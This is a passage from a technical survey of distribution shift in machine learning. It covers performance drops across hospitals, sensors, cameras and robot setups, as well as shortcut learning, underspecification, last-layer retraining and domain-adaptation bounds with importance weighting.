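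The practice remains common. Of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues checked, eight split their records at random, nine split them by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. Seventeen reported results above 97%. Such scores can be misleading. In a simulation of 48 bearings, the real signs of a fault allowed at most 90.3% accuracy, but classifiers tested on bearings from their own training set exceeded that limit.

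Training on more bearings raised the scores on new ones, even when the total number of training samples stayed the same. Features calculated from shaft speed and bearing geometry, with formulas like those above, helped on one dataset. In separate tests of tuned models on new bearings, a random forest, which is an older method, scored 85.1% on CWRU using such features, compared with 74.5% for the best network. On Paderborn the network scored 79.6% and the random forest 69.8%. But when the network was set to catch 90% of faults there, it wrongly reported an inner-ring fault in 24% of the records without one, and an outer-ring fault in 60%. Each of these tests used data from only one test bench. Moving to another machine would also change the mounting, the sensor and the path the vibration travels.

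### Tissue images from another hospital

Moving to a new hospital usually changes the patients, scanners and laboratory procedures all at once. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets in which each example is labelled with its domain, trained standard networks on them by ERM, and compared in-distribution with out-of-distribution performance. The table shows six of the datasets.

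| Dataset and task | What changes | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: find tumours in tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam: name the animal | Camera location | F1, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| RxRx1: identify an altered gene from cell images | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| GlobalWheat: find heads of wheat | Place and time | Accuracy, averaged over domains | 63.3% | 49.6% |
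| FMoW: classify land use from satellites | Year and region | Accuracy in worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Py150: complete computer code | Code repository | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

A lower score in a new place may only mean that the task is harder there. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to tell apart in densely planted fields. For the cell, wheat and satellite images, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second network on a mixture of source and target data and compared it, on target images, with the network trained only on source data. The network trained on the mixture scored much better, so the images themselves were not too hard.

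Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large performance drops for WILDS, so its gaps don't show how often real shifts reduce performance. They also list shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including new locations for object detection in driving scenes, and new product categories or later years for sentiment classification of reviews.

For Camelyon17, the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores come from different images. Each input is a 96-pixel-wide patch of a lymph-node slide, and the network predicts whether its centre contains tumour. Miller and colleagues report 302,436 training patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, 33,560 in-distribution test patches, and 85,054 out-of-distribution test patches from ten slides at another hospital. Tumour and normal patches are equally common in every set, so a change in class frequencies cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

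However, the in-distribution patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, much like test records from bearings seen in training. The 22.9-point gap therefore reflects both new slides and a new hospital. The hospital effect includes differences in staining, scanner and patients, and ten slides from one hospital are a small sample of each. The training runs behind the 70.3% average also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

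Recording the same tissue with two instruments removes the difference between patients. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, imaged prostate tissue in ten infrared bands, then stained the same sections and photographed them in ordinary colour. They trained a separate network on each kind of image and tested both on new patients. The colour network was 83.9% accurate and the infrared one 76.4%, although the infrared images contained enough information to do better. A classifier trained on artificial stained images, which another network generated from the infrared images, reached 83.2%.

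The infrared network had mostly ignored shapes and textures. Removing all spatial detail and retraining lowered its score by less than half a point, compared with more than 20 points for the colour network. This difference shows that the choice of sensor affects which features a network learns, even from identical tissue. It does not measure the loss from moving a model between instruments, because Oh and colleagues tested each network on its own instrument.

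### Medical models at new sites

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from an institution that supplied no training data. Musa, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 imaging studies in *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* and found that performance fell by 10–25% on unseen populations. They included only studies that explicitly addressed differences between populations, so losses may be smaller elsewhere. They also note that hospitals can differ in diagnostic criteria and labelling practices, which adds concept shift to any change in the images.

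Models that use patient records also lose accuracy. A review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* pooled 28 studies, with 60,796 patients, of models that predict dangerous cooling during surgery. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the average C-index, a ranking score like AUROC, fell from 0.84 in internal validation to 0.76 in external validation. Many of these models are clinical risk models that use a few measurements, such as age and body temperature, so the loss is not limited to deep learning.

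A model that predicts delirium in hospital patients aged 60 and over, partly from clinicians' written notes, performed nearly as well at a second hospital as at the first. Its developers built it at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and ran it without retraining at Mount Sinai Morningside, where patients were about three years older. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second, from 33,095 admissions in total. Both hospitals belong to one health system, so the study does not show how well the model would perform with another system's notes and routines.

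About three-quarters of the model's alarms at the new hospital were false, compared with about four-fifths at its original hospital, even though its AUROC was lower at the new one. As with the fault detector, the share of real alarms depends on how common the condition is and where staff set the threshold. A small fall in AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how much extra work nurses will have.

Wearable sensors gave a much worse result in a tremor study in *Frontiers in Neurology*. The study used 278 accelerometer recordings from 78 patients at several centres to try to distinguish essential tremor from tremor linked to dystonia, a movement disorder. *AI Tremor Models Fail Across Different Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that accuracy reached 90.2% within a single centre, but none of more than 7,000 features worked across centres. The centres also used different recording protocols, and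 their specialists diagnosed tremors inconsistently, so the sensors may not be the only cause of the failure.

To test performance across scanners, a study in the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine* trained networks to grade prostate cancer from MRI scans and tested them on scans from a domain left out of training. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* that ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.613. This is not far above guessing, but without a matching score for familiar scanners, it does not show how much the change of scanner lowered performance.

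### Cameras and lighting

In a laboratory, researchers can keep the subject fixed and change only the camera and the light. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them again. They switched two lamps on and off and varied the ISO, shutter speed and aperture (the width of the lens opening). The test part of their dataset, ImageNet-ES, uses 1,000 pictures from 200 classes.

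ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly but only 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure. Its accuracy averaged 50.2% over 27 manual settings and reached 80.1% with the best one, which Baek and colleagues identified afterwards from the results. The accuracy of DINOv2-g, a much larger pretrained network, fell from 94.7% to 84.3% with automatic exposure. Switching the lamps under automatic exposure changed the accuracy of four networks by only 2.4 to 4.4 points.

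Training on digitally altered pictures did not improve accuracy under these physical changes. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on heavily altered pictures raised its accuracy on artificial corruptions from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%.

Unlike most objects, a screen emits its own light, so *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a dataset of 192,000 photographs of objects that do not emit light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these objects are printed pictures, photographed under six kinds of lighting. *Adaptive Camera Sensor* also introduced Lens, a method that picks the exposure at which the network is most confident.

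For *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues printed 20 of the same pictures and photographed them in four ways. The table gives accuracy averaged over 12 models. The last column uses whichever exposure turned out best for each picture and model.

| Arrangement | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best exposure |
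|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

Enlarging the print raised accuracy with automatic exposure by more than 30 points in the wide view, and Lens lost its 21-point advantage over automatic exposure. A typical picture covered about 310 × 235 pixels in the first new arrangement and 5,185 × 3,855 in the last. Much of the apparent effect of light and exposure in the original benchmark may therefore come from how the pictures were printed and photographed.

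Yuan and colleagues suggest that the original camera may have set its exposure for the white page around each picture, leaving the picture too dark. They could not check this without the uncropped photographs, and their own camera, lens and lights differed from the originals. When they photographed four real objects, automatic exposure again beat Lens, by 62.5% to 51.4%, but four objects are too few for a firm conclusion.

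### Robots with a moved camera

Many robots use a policy, a network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. If a camera one metre above a table tilts by 5°, the point on the table at the centre of its image shifts by about 9 cm. A policy that learned before the tilt to reach for objects at the image centre would still reach for the old point and miss a small object. As with shaft speed, the same input now requires a different output, which the policy can't reliably produce unless it can detect what has changed.

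One policy tested on a real robot arm succeeded much more often in dim light than with a rotated camera. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports ten trials on each of five tasks per condition. The policy succeeded in 49 of 50 trials in normal conditions, 46 after the experimenters dimmed the light from about 300 to 27 lux, and 11 after they rotated the camera by about 13°. Sweeping a cylinder was the only task on which the policy did worse in dim light, but also the only one on which it still succeeded in most trials after the camera change (8 of 10).

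The experimenters measured the light with a phone, so their readings do not show how dark the policy's images became. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes a similar test, with 80 trials of four policies on a real robot arm. The cameras compensated so well that the images were barely darker. Such tests cannot show whether the policy tolerates darkness or the camera corrects for it.

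In simulation, too, changes of camera position do more harm than changes of light. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tested a policy called GR00T N1.5 on 80 simulated household episodes, with and without each change. The policy succeeded in 59 unaltered episodes, 57 with the strongest lighting change, 44 with a medium camera rotation and 48 with the strongest rotation. Under the lighting change, ten successes became failures and eight failures became successes, so more outcomes changed than the net loss of two suggests.

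In the simulated tests of *RoboLab* (2026), policies succeeded in 90–100% of trials across lighting changes, including a 500-fold change in intensity. They also tolerated some movement of the external camera, but usually needed the camera on the robot's wrist to stay close to its normal position.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a simulated benchmark that varies seven things: the camera, the robot's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of objects. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) used it to compare six openly available policies, which averaged 58.3% success under camera changes and 60.4% under changes to the robot's starting position. Even the policy that lost least overall scored 11.2 points lower than on unaltered tasks. On the same benchmark, the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% across all seven changes, and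 large rearrangements of objects and new viewpoints remained difficult. In the real-world tests in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), extra objects hurt the simulation-trained policies most and lighting changes hurt them least.

A new camera position need not cause a large loss. In simulation, *VersaCamVLA* (2026) found that unseen camera positions lowered the score of a general policy, π0.5, by 16 points, but lowered that of a policy designed for different camera arrangements by only 0.8. Results also depend on the task. On a real robot with an unfamiliar camera, the method in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) succeeded in all 30 attempts at moving a laptop lid, but in only 14 of 30 at a task with a headphone stand, which required precise alignment and accurate depth estimation.

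In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) altered only the images that the policy received, leaving the simulated scene unchanged, to isolate the effect of the image. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 trials with normal images, 17 with a black rectangle over part of the view, and all 100 with changed colours. It is hard to see how changing the colours could improve performance this much, so something other than the images may also have contributed to the differences between runs.

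## Why training favours features that do not carry over

The models in the last two sections mostly did well on new data from the same source as their training data, so the features they used predicted the label there. A common explanation for why they lost accuracy elsewhere has four premises.

1. Several features predict the label in the training data.
2. The average training error does not determine which of these features a network should use.
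3. Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting the weights, tends to produce networks that rely on the features that are easiest to learn.
4. Some of those features no longer predict the label in other settings.

If all four are true, accuracy falls in those settings. There is strong evidence that misleading features exist and that networks use them. It is less clear what makes a feature easy to learn, and whether networks fail to learn the better features or only give them too little weight.

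### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could therefore use shape, location or the number of white pixels to separate the two classes without error, both on the training pictures and on new pictures of the same kind. When the stars and moons appeared in other places, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned to classify them by location.

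Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as the whole decision rule based on such a feature. The intended rule would still work under other conditions, and which rule is intended depends on what people want from the model. How easy a shortcut is to learn also depends on the network. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, could not have used location in this way.

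Ordinary datasets contain many such features. Most ImageNet pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding it. In a public archive of skin images, nearly half of the images of benign lesions show a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside the lesion, and none of the images of malignant lesions do.

Sometimes the training error does favour one feature, but that feature does not carry over. Doctors often draw ink marks around lesions they judge to be cancerous, and their judgement may use information that is not in the picture. When it does, a network that ignores the ink will be less accurate on the source data than one that uses it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. More data from the same clinics would not correct it, because the best possible predictor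 for those clinics uses the ink.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Chest X-rays are one of the best-documented cases. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, separately and together. The table gives AUROC on patients who were not in the training data.

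| Training data | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at NIH | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

On a test set that pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images, the network trained on both reached an AUROC of 0.931, far above its score at either hospital alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. In the combined collections, about 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. A model that recognised only the hospital would rank all of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking images by hospital alone would score 0.861. A network they trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of images from these two sites.

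They then tested the explanation by drawing new training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on the pooled test set but not in Indiana.

The score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 because the network could no longer gain from telling the two hospitals apart, not because it became worse at finding pneumonia. In Indiana it scored at least as well as it had within Mount Sinai or within NIH. The Indiana figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

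The networks trained at a single hospital lost accuracy at the other one. A mark that identifies the hospital cannot explain this, because it was the same on every image they trained on. Departments may have provided a similar shortcut, because networks could identify them too and they can differ greatly in how many of their patients are ill. Differences in patients, equipment and labelling may also have contributed. Of the five comparisons between a familiar and an unfamiliar hospital, three showed a statistically significant fall in accuracy.

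### Equally good models that differ elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new source data but behave differently under other conditions. They give the example of a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person at first infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days, so early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit early case counts equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is 30% in the first and less than 5% in the second.

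D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep learning by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The researchers tested them on ObjectNet and on digitally altered ImageNet pictures.

| Test pictures | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
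| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

On pixelated pictures, the accuracy of two copies could differ by several points, and their ImageNet scores did not reliably predict which would do better. But all 50 copies did badly on pixelated pictures, and their scores on ObjectNet were low and almost equal, so most of the loss came from something they shared rather than from the seed. However, D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed samples only a small part of the possible models.

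The differences matter more in some applications. Ten networks for detecting eye disease, fine-tuned from different random seeds, performed similarly on familiar cameras, but their scores varied more on a type of camera absent from training. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, and all of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. On sentences designed to expose stereotypes about occupations, the correlation between a copy's gender bias and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

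A shortcut is a wrong feature, while underspecification means that the data and training procedure do not determine a single model. Either can occur without the other. The ink marks are a shortcut that the source data favour, so every well-trained network can be expected to use them. The epidemic model is underspecified but contains no misleading feature. The stars and moons example involves both, because several rules fit the training pictures equally well and the network learned one that fails elsewhere.

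### What makes a feature easy to learn

One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions and leave more complicated features unused. Geirhos and colleagues attribute it partly to gradient descent and partly to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Once a simple feature gives the right answers, the loss is low and little remains to push the weights towards other features.

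*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports an extreme case, using a test from earlier work on simplicity bias. The top half of each picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was a car or a truck. In training, both halves always indicated the same label. When the researchers tested the network on pictures whose halves disagreed, with the vehicle as the correct label, its worst-group accuracy was 0%.

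The infrared tissue images described earlier also fit this account. Oh and colleagues measured how much the network's predictions changed when they distorted colour, shape or texture. For infrared images, distorting the colour bands caused 79% of the total change. Spatial detail added about five points of accuracy on the training set but barely affected accuracy on new patients, so the network had learned some spatial features, but most of them did not carry over.

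In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) argue that simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also use the background when the object is simple to recognise and predicts the label better. They describe two mechanisms that cause this reliance on the background even in a linear classifier.

A classifier could sort 100 pictures of cows and camels using two features. The animal's shape, x₁, is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The background, x₂, is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and x₂ equals x₁ in 90 of the pictures. The classifier answers "cow" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, where w₁ and w₂ are weights. The two features are equally simple, and shape alone is enough to classify every picture correctly.

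**Statistical skew** comes from how often the background matches. If both weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label (+1 for cows, −1 for camels). That average is 1 for shape and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the background, so after one step the background has 80% as much weight as the shape. For a background that matches with probability p, the average is 2p − 1.

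Later steps correct this very slowly. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy, and very small steps, the weights after training time t satisfy

w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 1.8t) and w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 0.2t).

| Training time t | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

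The weight on the background never shrinks. It matters less only because the weight on shape keeps growing, and that growth slows as the loss falls. The classifier still gets all 100 pictures right, but at t = 10 it would classify a camel on grass as a cow if the background were 2.2 times as strong as in training.

**Geometric skew** remains no matter how long training lasts. Gradient descent on such data eventually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For the 100 pictures above, those weights are 1 for shape and 0 for the background. Now suppose that a few of the 90 typical pictures show animals that are hard to make out, with a shape value of only +0.2 or −0.2, and that none of the ten untypical pictures do.

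A classifier that uses only shape now needs a weight of 5 to give the hard animals a score of 1. With weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on the background, a hard cow on grass scores 0.33 + 0.67 = 1 and a clear cow on sand scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. These weights have a combined length of 1.8 instead of 5, so this is the maximum-margin solution. But a hard cow on sand scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier misclassifies it as a camel.

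Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in general, the weight on the background is between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1, where r is the length of the weights needed to classify the untypical examples without the background, divided by the length needed for all examples. In the example, r = 1/5, so the weight is between 0.11 and 4. The fewer untypical examples there are, the smaller r tends to be, because a small sample contains fewer hard cases. The researchers confirmed on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 that classifying more examples requires larger weights.

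They also isolated statistical skew in real networks. They started with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pictures, then copied the matching ones until there were ten for every non-matching one. Copying changes the frequencies but adds no harder examples, so it creates no geometric skew. Networks trained on the copied data still relied more on the misleading feature.

A feature can therefore be easy to learn for reasons other than simplicity. The model may come to rely on it because it matches the label in most examples, or because it lets the model fit the hard examples without large weights.

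### Good features with too little weight

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for testing whether image models rely on backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

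Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 until it classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest for any combination of bird and background, was 60.0%. When they stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. The network apparently learned the background first and fitted the exceptions later, partly in ways that did not help with new pictures.

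To test whether such a network had learned anything useful about the birds, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey at test time, without retraining. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any birds on the wrong background. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the others had learned nearly as much about birds.

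The researchers then kept all the layers except the last, and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps identify the bird when most birds appear on their usual background.

These results contradict the strong version of the third premise, that training on an easy feature prevents a network from learning the harder one. They support a weaker version, in which the network learns both features but its last layer gives the easy one too much weight. The cows and camels example fits the weaker version, since both features are available from the start. If the background matches in half of the pictures, 2p − 1 is zero and gradient descent gives the background no weight. Kirichenko and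 colleagues also found that the network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in a linear classifier.

The networks may have had useful features before they saw Waterbirds, because they were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, however, Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without pretraining, as long as the two halves disagreed in at least 1% of the training pictures. When the halves never disagreed, a new last layer could not reliably recover the difference between cars and trucks.

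Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the method on the skin images with coloured patches. There were no real images of malignant lesions with patches, so they pasted patches onto some malignant lesions.

| Skin images | Original last layer | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
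| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The new last layer missed far fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Le and colleagues also used heat maps to examine individual features, and found some that responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can only change the weight of the whole feature, so it cannot keep the response to the lesion and discard the response to the patch. Le and colleagues concede that heat maps are imperfect evidence.

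### Texture or shape

For several years, texture was the best-known example of an easy feature. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and convolutional networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet usually named the texture. In later tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of such cases. Retraining only the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. How the last layer weights features therefore explains only part of the preference for texture.

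A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when cues disagree, but not how much it depends on each. Suppose a network always gives texture a weight of 0.55 and shape 0.45. It could follow texture in every conflict, yet removing shape might reduce its accuracy almost as much as removing texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore suppressed one kind of cue at a time. They found that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that newer architectures and training methods can greatly reduce this dependence.

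Burgert and colleagues also found that models for everyday photographs depended most on shape and those for medical images on colour, while those for satellite and aerial images depended more strongly on texture. This is evidence against a fixed preference for texture in the networks themselves. Local shape can still be a shortcut, for example if a network recognises an ear without using the outline of the whole animal.

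### Large vision-language models

Models that take both images and text learn from far more varied data than Waterbirds, but they also make errors that look like shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* describes a benchmark of 124 multiple-choice questions about real pictures, each with a cue that suggests a wrong answer. For example, a person carrying ski poles may be walking, or someone may hold an umbrella in sunshine. Fifteen models, the newest from 2025, scored between 15.3% and 37.9% on these questions, while guessing would score 40.7%. The models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

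Scores below the level of guessing suggest that the cues drew the models towards wrong answers. The size of the gap is less informative, because the benchmark's makers started from questions that one of the models, GPT-4o, had got wrong. They checked each cue by generating pictures with and without it, and kept the question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points. On the generated pictures with cues, the best model scored 51.5%. These figures show that the failures exist, but not how often users would meet them or how well newer models would do.

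A prompt telling GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering raised its score on the real pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%. As with Waterbirds, at least some of the necessary information was available to the model but had too little influence on the answer.

### More tasks, and cases that training never covered

A single task with a few broad labels makes it easy for a network to rely on shortcuts. A network trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds can classify most of the training pictures correctly from the background alone. If it also has to name the species, the background is not enough, because many species share each kind of background. The loss stays high until the network represents details of the birds.

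Extra tasks help in this way only if the same shortcut does not also solve them. Zech and colleagues trained their X-ray networks to predict nine diagnoses at once. But an enlarged heart appeared in 33.7% of Mount Sinai's images and 2.5% of NIH's, and fluid around the lungs appeared in 46.1% and 11.9%, so the hospital was a useful clue for those diagnoses too. Even when a second task forces a network to learn better features, the last layer for the first task can still rely mostly on the shortcut.

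A model can also lose accuracy without relying on a shortcut. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misleading correlations from cases where an input attribute takes a value that never occurred in training. Waterbirds has the first problem, because it contains both kinds of bird and both kinds of background, but some combinations are rare. If a fault detector is trained without any records at high load, no training example resembles the new input. There may be no misleading feature to remove, and the network may never have learned the features it needs.

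An engineer can sometimes tell whether a network has already learned the useful features by removing the suspected shortcut, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the grey backgrounds, or by training a new last layer on a few labelled examples from the new setting. If accuracy recovers, the features were already there; otherwise, the network probably needs training data that cover the new cases.

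Many real failures may combine shortcuts with a lack of coverage in the training data. The bearing networks tested by Vieira and colleagues may have used each bearing's own vibration pattern as a shortcut, but a new bearing may also vibrate unlike any in the training set. Training on more bearings helped, as it would have with either problem.

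## What can be guaranteed in a new setting, and aligning two datasets

An engineer who moves a fault detector to a new plant usually has labelled records from the old plant but only unlabelled records from the new one. Domain adaptation uses both sets of records to fit a model to the new plant, the target. Unlabelled records alone cannot identify the shift between the plants, so every method relies on an assumption about it. Learning theory can show which assumptions guarantee a low target error.

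### A bound on target error

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers tasks with two labels and a fixed class of models, such as all linear classifiers or all networks with a given architecture. For every model h in the class,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The term ½d measures how much the source and target inputs differ, as far as the models in the class can detect. Any two models disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those two shares over all pairs of models in the class. The term λ is the source error plus the target error of h*, the model in the class for which that sum is smallest. If λ is large, no model in the class does well in both settings.

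The proof takes three steps.

1. If h is wrong about a target input, then either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. If they disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong about it. Their disagreement on the source is therefore at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

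Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

The fault detector erred on 2% of records at low load and 20% at high load. Nine-tenths of the source records were at low load, so its source error was 3.8%. Suppose another model in the class errs on only 1% of records at each plant, so that λ is at most 2%. A flexible class will contain two models that agree on every low-load record and disagree on every high-load one. They disagree on 10% of source records and 90% of records at the new plant, so ½d is 80% and the bound is 3.8% + 80% + 2% = 85.8%. The detector's true error at the new plant was 18.2%, and guessing would give 50%.

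A more restricted class of models gives a better guarantee. Suppose that, for any two models in the class, the rate at which they disagree differs by at most 20 points between low and high load. Then ½d is at most 0.8 × 20% = 16%, and the bound falls to 21.8%. Deep networks are a flexible class, so their bound is usually closer to the first figure. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call such bounds overly pessimistic because they describe the worst member of the class. Measuring λ also requires target labels.

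The difference in inputs is easier to estimate. An engineer can train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it misclassifies a fraction a of source inputs and a fraction b of target inputs, ½d is generally at least 1 − a − b. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from two sites, which puts ½d close to 1. The bound then allows any error rate, although the pneumonia networks lost only part of their accuracy between those hospitals.

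Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on linear classifiers that labeled Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. With books or DVDs as the source and clothing as the target, their estimate of the distance term alone was well above 50%. But more distant product categories led to higher errors, so the theory helped compare sources even when it could not predict accuracy.

They also worked out when to stop using source data if some target labels are available. With values close to those of the review data, the limit is about 3,130 labelled target reviews. Beyond that, their bound is lowest when training uses no source data, however many source reviews there are, because the error from the mismatch outweighs any benefit from the extra data.

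### Giving source examples different weights

Under covariate shift, source examples can represent the target if those with inputs that are more common in the target count for more. The importance weight of an example is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p is the density of the source inputs and q the density of the target inputs. Averaging a loss over the source with these weights gives the target average, because p(x) cancels:

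Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × L(x) = Σ q(x) × L(x).

For the fault detector, a low-load record gets a weight of 10%/90% = 1/9 and a high-load record a weight of 90%/10% = 9. The weighted error on the old test set is

0.9 × 1/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 9 × 20% = 18.2%,

which is exactly the error at the new plant. An engineer who trusts the covariate-shift assumption can calculate it from the new plant's loads, without labelling a single new record. Using the same weights in training makes errors at high load more costly.

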